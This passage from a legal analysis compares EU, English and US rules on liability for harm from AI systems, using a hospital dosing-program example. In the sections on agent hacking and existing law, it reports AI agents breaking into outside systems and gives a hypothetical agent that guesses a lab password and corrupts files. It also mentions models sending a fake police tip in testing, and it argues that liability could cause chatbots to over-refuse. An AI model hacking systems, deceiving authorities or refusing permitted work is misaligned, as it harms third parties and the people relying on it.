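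None of this determines whether the public may expect a program that performs well overall or a correct dose every time. Suppose the program injures 10 patients per million doses where pharmacists injure 100. Its developer can argue that the public was entitled to something safer than a pharmacist and got it, while a patient who received a tenfold overdose can argue that the public is entitled to a program that never makes that error. The directive's wording supports both readings. Any court is likely to find a tenfold overdose unacceptable, but the result is harder to predict for a dose slightly too high for someone with a rare kidney disorder.

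A court may not find a product defective solely because a better one exists or comes along later. This rule would be an obstacle to the last stage of Abbott's proposal, at least in the version where the safest program on the market sets the standard for all others.

### Proving it

The patient has to prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. Without help, a patient would often have no hope of proving this for a machine-learning model, and the directive's drafters seem to have known that.

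The patient can first ask for evidence. Once the facts make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, which could include test results, records of earlier complaints and the version history. It can also order the developer to present technical material in an understandable form and, according to the preamble, to compile new documents. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by holding a closed hearing, but they are not a general reason to refuse disclosure. The developer can also request evidence from the patient. A practical weakness is that the logs showing what the nurse entered and what the program returned may belong to the hospital, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

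The court presumes that a product was defective if the developer withholds evidence it should have disclosed, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The European Union's example of a broken safety rule is a product that cannot log its own operation where the law requires it to. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, and a dose ten times too high seems comparable. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

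The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The patient has to argue that this difficulty exists, but does not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. The developer can rebut this presumption and all the others.

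How much this helps depends on the country. According to the preamble, ordinary national standards often require a high degree of probability, and in those countries having to show only that a defect is "likely" is a real reduction in the burden of proof. In Ireland, the civil standard is normally "more likely than not", so a patient who can show that a defect is likely has nearly proved it already. Irish judges could give the presumption more effect by reading "likely" as less than the ordinary standard, but the text contains no instruction to do so.

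None of the directive's articles mentions artificial intelligence, but the factor about continued learning will seldom matter for anything else, and the preamble lists machine learning among the sources of technical complexity. These provisions are therefore neutral in wording but apply mainly to AI. Their neutrality still has some practical effect. The preamble also gives the link between a medicine and an injury as an example of complexity, so a drug company can face the same presumption as a model developer. The patient never has to prove that the dosing program was AI, because a calculator whose code is too tangled for any expert to understand qualifies for the presumption as readily as a learned model does. The Commission's companion proposal on fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, would have required proof that the program was AI, but the Commission has withdrawn it.

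### The developer's way out

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. That defence remains, except where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, as most software companies can. The European Union expressly includes defects that machine-learning algorithms introduce after release. These limits also apply to conventional software, so if an update to a calculator program misplaces a decimal point two years after the sale, the developer is liable.

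Under the more important defence, a developer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was within its control. The benchmark is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the developer's own ignorance is irrelevant.

Suppose again that an unusual way of writing a date of birth triggers tenfold overdoses, and that no reasonable test would have exposed the flaw. Courts could hold that the flaw was discoverable, because science allowed someone to enter such a date and reveal it. The defence would then fail, and the developer would pay for a flaw that it could not reasonably have been expected to find. If courts instead accept the developer's argument that a flaw is undiscoverable when it hides among billions of possible inputs, the defence could cover many of the errors peculiar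 to learned models, and the patient would be in much the same position as under negligence law. The preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour supports the patient, although a preamble cannot override an article. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and may introduce new exclusions for particular types of product if they can justify them, so the same model could be subject to different rules in different countries.

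Because the developer can still send updates after release, the defence that a flaw was undiscoverable does not depend only on what could be known at the release date. Once the first hospital reports an overdose, the flaw is discoverable, and the defence is unlikely to succeed against claims by patients whom the same program injures months later. But if a faulty update injured one patient in each of 300 hospitals on the same night, the defence might still succeed against all 300 claims.

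The remaining defences matter less in the dosing case. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the directive does not cover harm during pre-release testing. It is also not liable if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. It cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract, and national law cannot cap the total liability. The patient has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the defendant. The claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

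### The losses covered, and the three patients

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so the patient's $200,000 in treatment and lost earnings qualifies. Compensation for pain depends on national law, as does any claim by the relative who fell ill from the shock. The directive also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes. It covers the destruction of data only if nobody used the data professionally, which may include a family's photographs but excludes the hospital's accounts.

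Under the directive, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim. If the dosing program orders too much stock, the pharmacy has to rely on other law for compensation, which is the result Soyer and Tettenborn recommended. Jake Moffatt, who lost money on an air fare because of a chatbot's answer, would also have had no claim. The directive leaves out much of the harm that chatbots and hiring software cause.

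For the original wrong dose, the calculator's patient and the model's patient now have the same claim against the developer. The calculator's patient will usually find it easier to win, since an expert can point to the faulty line of code, but the presumptions narrow the difference. The directive does not apply to services as such, so the pharmacist's patient has to prove negligence. That patient is still compensated if the pharmacist was careless. But when a careful pharmacist and a program make the same mistake, and it looks unavoidable, only the program's patient has any prospect of compensation.

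The European Union says that claimants should enjoy the same protection "irrespective of the technology involved". Its rules achieve this across products, but they do not guarantee the same protection when a person does the work instead. If a pharmacist carelessly approves a figure from a defective program, negligence and product liability rules both apply, and the pharmacist's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient.

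### The English proposals

England could soon adopt a similar rule. On its *Product liability* page, the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends law reform, provisionally proposes defining "product" to include software and AI systems, whether supplied on a physical medium or by download. If Parliament enacted this definition, it would remove the obstacle that Soyer and Tettenborn found in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which still applies. The Commission's consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027.

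The Commission would go further than the EU on online platforms. The directive covers platforms mainly for their role in selling other people's goods. The Commission proposes the same kind of liability for online marketplaces, but would also treat the design components and features of social media and other platforms as products in their own right. A claimant could then argue that an endless feed is defective. The Commission also proposes a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm, which such claimants would often need.

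The Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and what it calls a risk-sharing mechanism in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty. It gives two main reasons for reform. The present law focuses on damage from tangible products and may not have kept up with digital ones. And although the 1987 Act was meant to make it straightforward for consumers to get compensation, the few reported cases suggest that claimants struggle to prove defect and causation in complex technical disputes. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) had already asked whether the definition of a product should include software. According to the law firm Freshfields, they said that proof can be difficult, for example, because AI is "opaque even to experts" and because defects in emerging technologies may be latent. *Product Liability reform*, a note from the law firm CMS,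 adds autonomy to these examples.

Much of this reasoning is about AI, but the proposed remedies apply to every product. The presumption will need careful wording. English courts, like Irish ones, normally ask only whether something is more likely than not, so a presumption that required the patient to show a likely defect would add very little.

The government may extend liability for software to losses from cyber breaches. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reported that the October 2026 budget promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for such breaches, building on the Commission's review. The hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Most of that was presumably business loss, which product liability for consumers does not cover, so treating software as a product would not be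 enough to recover it.

### American courts and the word "product"

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's definition. Product liability there is mostly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines a product as tangible personal property. It lets courts include other things if people distribute and use them much as they do tangible property.

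Courts have long distinguished between defective products and misleading ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A dosing calculator resembles such a chart. But in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring tool that helped judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, because the tool was neither tangible nor commercially distributed and it offered information and guidance.

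In late 2023, two courts in California disagreed about whether product liability claims could proceed against social media platforms. A state judge rejected those claims but allowed a negligence claim. A month later, a federal judge assessed the platforms' features individually and allowed product liability claims about some of them, including weak parental controls.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question for generative AI. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer. On 21 May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as an alleged failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas or expression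 in the chatbots' replies. She decided only that Garcia had described a valid claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

Conway's distinction gives claimants a reason to word their complaints carefully. The patient would do better to complain that the developer left out a dose limit than that the model returned the wrong number, though both complaints concern the same injury. Later decisions have not agreed on an approach. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc, a law professor at Maastricht University, reports that the same online gambling app counted as a product in one state and not in another. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question only for AI systems.

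### Testing a design

A claimant who persuades an American court that software is a product still has to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a bolt missing from one crane. This category usually fits software poorly, because every copy is the same. A product can also be defective because it lacks a proper warning. Most claims about a wrong dose would concern the design, and courts use two main tests for design defects.

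Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The test resembles the EU standard and is likewise hard to apply to a program that is safe on average but occasionally behaves bizarrely. Ordinary people may also have no settled expectations about how a learned model fails.

The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. Under the *Restatement*, the claimant must generally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that omitting that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Suppose a ceiling on doses would have prevented 8 of the program's 10 injuries per million doses. At $200,000 per injury, the ceiling would save $1.6 million. If it sends 5,000 unusual doses to a pharmacist, reviewing them at $20 each would cost $100,000. The design without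 the ceiling is therefore defective, and a patient whom the ceiling would have protected should win.

Liability is harder to establish for the other two injuries. The patient might propose different training data as the alternative design, but retraining could protect people with one kidney disorder and injure more people with another. The claim fails unless an expert can show that the retrained model would have been safer overall. The patient injured by the calculator does not face this problem, because the alternative design is the same formula with the decimal point in the right place.

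Under the risk-utility test for design defects, courts consider foreseeable risks and the cost of precautions, much as they would in deciding whether the developer was negligent. Calling the liability "strict" therefore makes less difference than it appears to. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. For an opaque model, this shift in the burden of proof may matter more than whether the court calls the model a product.

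Catherine Sharkey, the New York University law professor who co-wrote *Untangling AI Liability*, makes the best-known case for applying product liability to AI in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). Sharkey starts from medical devices, which American law subjects to both federal regulation and product liability. Approval before sale is less informative for devices that learn in use, so regulators need to monitor them afterwards. Lawsuits help by revealing evidence about injuries, and they deter careless design while regulation catches up. Product liability also puts the cost of failures on developers, who can often prevent them more cheaply than hospitals or patients can. The argument that lawsuits reveal evidence is persuasive for repeated failures that lead to trials, but weaker where a case settles early, as *Garcia* did, and much of the evidence stays private.

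Under the risk-utility test, a developer with the safest practical design would often win. This partly addresses Abbott's worry that strict liability holds back safer machines, but it also makes the patient less likely to win.

Duffourc's more basic objection, according to the Legal Theory Blog abstract, is that courts can hold people and companies, but not products, to standards of behaviour under fault-based law. Defect tests suit things with a fixed condition, whereas AI-driven products behave. The objection is strongest for the two injuries that no dose ceiling would have prevented. In those cases, the patient can say that the program should have given the dose a careful pharmacist would have given, but may be unable to say how anyone should have built it differently. The first would be enough under Abbott's test, but the *Restatement*'s test generally requires the second.

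## Liability rules written for AI alone

Lawmakers who doubt that negligence and defect tests work for opaque software can write rules that apply only when an AI system was involved. Some of these rules make a claim easier to prove, and some make the defendant liable even without carelessness. Others give victims a new right to sue, remove a defence, or protect developers from claims that victims can already bring. Most are bills, drafts or abandoned proposals, but California's AB 316, which removes a defence, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

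### Proving what happened inside the model

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with its reform of product liability. The proposal applied to fault-based claims against developers and deployers under each country's tort law, and it kept the requirement of fault. It addressed the causal link between the fault and the AI system's output. Suppose the developer of the dosing model breaks a legal duty to check its training data, and the model later gives a patient the wrong dose. The patient would normally have to prove that the unchecked data led to that dose, which may be impossible with a learned model.

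Under the proposal, a court could order the developer or deployer of a system classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act to disclose evidence about it. The claimant would first have to ask for the evidence and show that the claim was plausible. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care at issue.

The court could also presume that the fault had led to the dose, but only if the patient showed that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced the model's output, and that the output had caused the injury. The defendant could rebut the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found that proving the link between the fault and the dose would be excessively difficult. The patient would receive whatever damages national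 law already allowed.

None of this would have helped the patient in the original example, where the developer and the hospital both took reasonable care. The preamble also excluded cases in which the AI system only gave advice that a person considered before acting, because the Commission thought causation was no harder to prove there than usual. A hospital where a pharmacist approves every figure might therefore fall outside the directive, even if the pharmacist approves hundreds per shift and almost never changes one.

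The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The revised Product Liability Directive similarly helps claimants prove their case for all kinds of products, so the withdrawal mainly affects people the directive doesn't cover, such as a job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software or a patient whose complaint is about how the hospital used a program.

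The European Parliament returned to the issue on 22 October 2026, in a debate on a global framework for AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where the manufacturer has to pay for the damage. The Product Liability Directive already treats the maker of a defective AI system much like the maker of a defective charger, which weakens the argument. But van Sparrentak also wants a liability act that covers testing and development, which would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive, since it does not cover testing before release.

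Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had made the same argument at a summit in Dublin a week earlier. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers and fine them, and those powers have applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But fines go to the public purse, and the Act gives an injured person no right to damages. The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, also of the centre-right, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

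### Paying without fault

Voss had led the European Parliament's work on a stricter scheme. In October 2020 the Parliament, which cannot propose EU laws, asked the Commission for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. An operator was anyone who had some control over the system's risks and benefited from running it, much like the owner of a car. In the dosing case, the hospital would be the operator. A developer that kept supplying data and essential support would also be an operator, unless product liability law already covered it. The patient could then claim the full amount from either the hospital or the developer.

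The claimant had to prove that the system had caused the harm. The operator could avoid liability only by proving force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, and not by proving that it had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously. It also had to carry insurance. In return, the regulation capped damages at €2 million for death or physical injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to a provable economic loss. Each cap applied to the total damages from one operation of a system, so victims would have to share. If a single overnight run set the doses for a ward and injured 20 patients who each lost €200,000, the losses would total €4 million and each patient would receive €100,000, half of their loss.

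An annex would list the high-risk systems. The operator of any other AI system would be presumed at fault, but could escape liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. The hospital in the example chose its software with care. If it also monitored and updated the model, it would owe the patient nothing unless dosing models were on the list, in which case it would owe the full loss. The Commission did not take up strict liability. Its 2022 proposal only provided for a review of the idea five years after the directive took effect.

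In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue when developers' agents cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the beneficiaries more broadly, as people harmed by emerging AI systems.

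This difference could decide the dosing case. A model that returns a figure when a nurse asks for one is hardly an agent, but a program that reads the charts, orders the drug and adjusts the pump probably is. If the draft covered the program, the patient would have a claim for $200,000 even against a careful developer, but would still have to show that the program caused the injury. The draft puts the cost primarily on the company that can change the model, whereas the Parliament's scheme puts it primarily on the hospital that runs it.

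### A federal claim for defective AI

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would declare every AI system a product, settling a question that has divided American courts. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a fixed-formula calculator, so the bill comes close to treating all software alike, even though its wording is specific to AI.

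Under the bill, a patient can hold a developer liable in four ways. The patient can show that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the model, or in providing instructions and warnings. The patient can also rely on an express promise, such as an advertisement claiming that the program never exceeds a safe dose. Finally, the developer is strictly liable if it released the model in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if it "exercised all possible care". In each case, the patient must prove the claim on the balance of probabilities.

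A patient who alleges careless design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, as under the *Restatement*. The patient does not need this proof if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". The court may also infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause this kind of accident and other causes were not solely responsible. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, doubts that this inference will work well for large models, because their behaviour depends so much on training data, safeguards and prompts that it is hard to call any result ordinary.

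The requirement to prove an alternative design refers to the claim for careless design, and the bill contains no equivalent for strict liability. Read literally, the bill would let patients win a strict liability claim by showing that the model was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if no ceiling on doses would have prevented their injuries. A court might instead apply the requirement to both claims, since the provision describes products that are "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", which is closer to the language of strict liability. Lanphear notes that the bill puts every kind of defect into a single category and does not explain what a defect in software is.

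Under the American bill, if a model breaks a mandatory safety rule, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. The EU directive creates only a rebuttable presumption of defectiveness. Obeying the rules would count in an American developer's favour without guaranteeing that it wins. The bill's definition of a design also includes unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in the product, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that a strange dose had nothing to do with the model's design.

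The U.S. Senate bill covers more kinds of loss than the EU directive. It includes financial and reputational injury, so an American in Jake Moffatt's position could sue over a chatbot's wrong answer about an air fare. It also includes any "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, a phrase that Lanphear thinks raises more questions than it answers. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could all sue. Victims could recover their legal fees as well as damages, whereas each side in a U.S. lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers. They would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

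A hospital would not be liable merely for licensing and using the model. It would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the model or deliberately misused it. The liability of a hospital that bought the program outright is less certain, because the definition of "developer" includes anyone who owns an AI system for their own commercial use.

If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the hospital can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. After the faulty update that injured one patient in each of 300 hospitals, each hospital could therefore owe its patient $200,000. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but an insolvent company can rarely pay much. This rule protects patients well, but it can make a careful hospital pay for the developer's defective product. It also gives hospitals a reason to ask how well insured their suppliers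 are. The bill would bar developers from using contracts to waive a deployer's rights under it or to unreasonably limit their own liability.

States could pass stronger protections, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. It would also apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the injury happened earlier, which the National Law Review says raises concerns about fairness and due process. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as merely introduced. It lapses on 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Lanphear thinks it unlikely to pass as written and points out that a federal product liability law of this kind would be unprecedented. A filibuster defeated an earlier attempt in the 1980s.

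### Agents that break into computers

Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers one kind of harm. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026, after AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their agents hacked outside systems, including the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators had announced plans to introduce the bill, but Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had already introduced it.

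The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Suppose the hospital's dosing agent can't find a patient's blood results, guesses a password to an outside laboratory's network and corrupts the laboratory's files. A pharmacist who did this on purpose would probably have committed a crime. But nobody at the hospital or the developer intended the break-in or knew about it, and the agent cannot be a defendant. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the same point about the summer's incidents to a Senate subcommittee, saying that the published reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

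The bill would amend the CFAA to cover both companies. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes its main provisions. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. A deployer, which the bill calls an operator, would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Hawley summarized this part as liability for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The penalties would be civil and criminal, and federal and state attorneys general could prosecute. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

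In the laboratory example, the hospital would probably escape liability because it had no idea that its dosing agent would break into anything. The developer would have more difficulty. After a series of public incidents, it could hardly claim it had no reason to expect a capable agent to hack, so the case would depend on its safeguards. That is essentially a negligence test, which is common in claims for damages but a low threshold for a prison sentence. If the agent then gave a patient the wrong dose, the bill would help the patient only if the hacking had caused the error.

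Ohm would go further in some respects. LaCasse reports that he suggested amending the CFAA to let victims sue developers and deployers, and imposing strict liability when a cyber incident involving AI leads to serious injury or death.

### Removing an excuse

California's AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, changes much less than any of these bills. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the claim requires, and can recover the same damages as before.

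The statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. So although a developer may not tell the court that its model chose the dose on its own, it may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen that dose. The second argument will often have the same effect as the first would have had.

AB 316 is more useful against a defendant who was careless. Tort law sometimes excuses a careless person when somebody else's independent act intervenes before the harm. A hospital that let an untested program control its pumps might try to present the program's decision as such an act, and AB 316 should prevent that. But courts might well have rejected the argument without a statute, as the tribunal in British Columbia did when Air Canada disclaimed responsibility for its chatbot. The main benefit may be to save plaintiffs in California the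 time and money of arguing about it.

### Shields for developers

Some proposals would bar certain claims against AI developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors their AI products make when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the model's design specification and a model card, which summarises how the model was trained and tested. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and keep these documents up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

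In the dosing example, a patient could not recover damages from a developer that had published its documents but carelessly skipped a test that would have caught the error. The pharmacist would remain liable for their own negligence, but a pharmacist who had read the documentation and had no reason to doubt the figure would not be negligent. The patient would then bear the whole $200,000 loss even though the developer had been careless. The argument for the bill is that professionals can judge when to rely on a tool if they have good information about it. That makes sense for limitations the developer knows about, but it makes little sense for errors that proper testing would have revealed, because a developer cannot document errors it has not found. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

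Several states have considered similar protection, including California in SB 813. Illinois's SB 3444, as it stood in April 2026, covered catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or property damage of at least $1 billion. A developer of the largest models would not be liable for such an event if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published the reports would therefore not be liable for ordinary negligence in the cases where the most people are hurt. A patient harmed by a single wrong dose would keep every existing claim, because that harm falls far below the threshold.

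Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, has a safe harbour that gives a defence to some companies that follow a recognised framework for managing risk. Only the state attorney general can enforce the statute, so the defence does not affect a patient's claim for damages under ordinary tort law.

### The case for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, Bloomberg, 2026).

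General law has a clear advantage over the narrower bills because it does not require anyone to predict the harm. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The Hawley-Murphy bill is about hacking, so it would not apply to that incident, but negligence law would apply to any injury that careless testing caused.

But Bessent's sentence describes strict liability, which existing American law seldom imposes. Someone who wanted creators to be liable for whatever they build would have to support something like the CLAIM draft. The lawyers Eastland interviewed had doubts even about the more modest claim that current law is good enough. They said existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. Ben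 Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, put the problem more strongly, telling Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His argument is convincing for crimes that require intent but less so for compensation, since a victim can still sue a developer whose carelessness let the agent act. Roll Call reports that Ohm, who favours new legislation, also told senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices could be used to hold AI companies accountable in civil courts.

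Lawyers also disagree about the CFAA. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit of the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. Bailey was unsure that an amendment would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the companies' position gets weaker with each incident. The first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it had not known this was possible, but no company can say so after the second or third case. Kajunju's argument works better for negligence, which depends on what a developer should have foreseen, than for the CFAA, because a developer can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular system.

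Courts might impose strict liability under existing law, without a new statute. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American courts could extend to advanced AI the rule for activities such as blasting, whose risks no amount of care can remove. Even a careful developer would then have to pay for harm, much as it would under the CLAIM draft. Until a court decides, neither developers nor victims can rely on the rule applying to AI.

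The administration has meanwhile asked for more than the law clearly requires. On 9 October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. The warning may change how companies behave, but it does not give an injured person a legal claim. At the Senate hearing nine days earlier, Senator Ruben Gallego complained that companies have no duty to report rogue models, and Ohm said that the law does not require them to report hacks of their most advanced models, 葉 reports.

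AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act largely leave existing claims in place and add to them, so the choice between existing law and new rules is also less stark than Bessent and Sacks suggest. The RISE Act and similar state bills conflict most directly with a policy of relying on lawsuits, because they block lawsuits that people could win today.

### Where each measure belongs

The table uses the five types of rule from the dosing example and gives the last known status of each measure.

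| Measure | Type of rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's scheme for high-risk operators | AI-specific, adding liability; also bars the autonomy defence | Requested in October 2020; the Commission did not adopt it |
| AI Liability Directive | AI-specific, adding liability through easier proof | Proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 |
| CLAIM Act | AI-specific, adding liability | Draft, October 2026 |
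| AI LEAD Act | AI-specific, adding liability; close to software-neutral in reach | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | AI-specific, adding liability | Announced in October 2026 |
| California AB 316 | AI-specific, barring a defence | In force since January 2026 |
| RISE Act | AI-specific, reducing liability | Introduced in June 2025 |
| California SB 813 | AI-specific, reducing liability | Bill, as of June 2025 |
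| Illinois SB 3444 | AI-specific, reducing liability | Bill, as of April 2026 |
| Existing negligence law | Actor-neutral in wording | In force |
| Existing product liability law | Software-neutral where courts treat software as a product | In force, but varies by state |

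## When a technology deserves a liability rule of its own

Showing that AI systems can hurt people is not enough to justify an AI-specific liability rule, because ladders, cars and pharmacists can hurt people too. People who want such a rule usually rely on one of four claims: that taking care cannot remove the risk, that victims have unusual trouble proving their cases, that one party is much better placed than the others to prevent the harm or insure against it, or that the losses could exceed what any defendant can pay. These claims call for different remedies, and none of the claims is true of everything people call AI.

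### Four grounds for special treatment

Residual harm is the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, and under negligence law the victims bear it. Suppose an AI service earns its developer $1 million a year but causes $3 million in injuries a year, however careful the developer is. Under negligence law, a careful developer owes nothing and keeps the service running. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $2 million a year and close the service, which is the better outcome if nobody else benefits from the service.

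But people cause residual harm too. The pharmacist in the dosing example injures 40 patients per million doses without any carelessness, while the program injures 10 in total. If residual harm alone justified strict liability, the case for it would be stronger for pharmacists than for the program.

The argument is stronger for the largest general-purpose models. Gabriel Weil argues that these may behave dangerously in ways that no one can yet predict or prevent, so a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a court can treat the release itself as negligent. A drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use, and a developer could breach its duty by releasing a model that it should know is too dangerous. This answers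 Weil where the model was too dangerous to release, but it doesn't help someone hurt by a model that a careful developer could have released.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns benefits that developers cannot charge for. If the service in the example also gave the public $5 million in free benefits, strict liability would still close it, and society would be $3 million worse off. Weil would address this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains a chatbot to answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm will make the chatbot refuse too often, however large the subsidy.

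When fault is hard to prove, that is a reason to make it easier to prove, which courts can do while still requiring fault. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide, or would make the developer prove that it took care. A tenfold overdose would presumably also count as an obvious malfunction. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway* proposes specific duties, including monitoring, emergency brakes and patching, and a presumption that anyone who neglects them was negligent.

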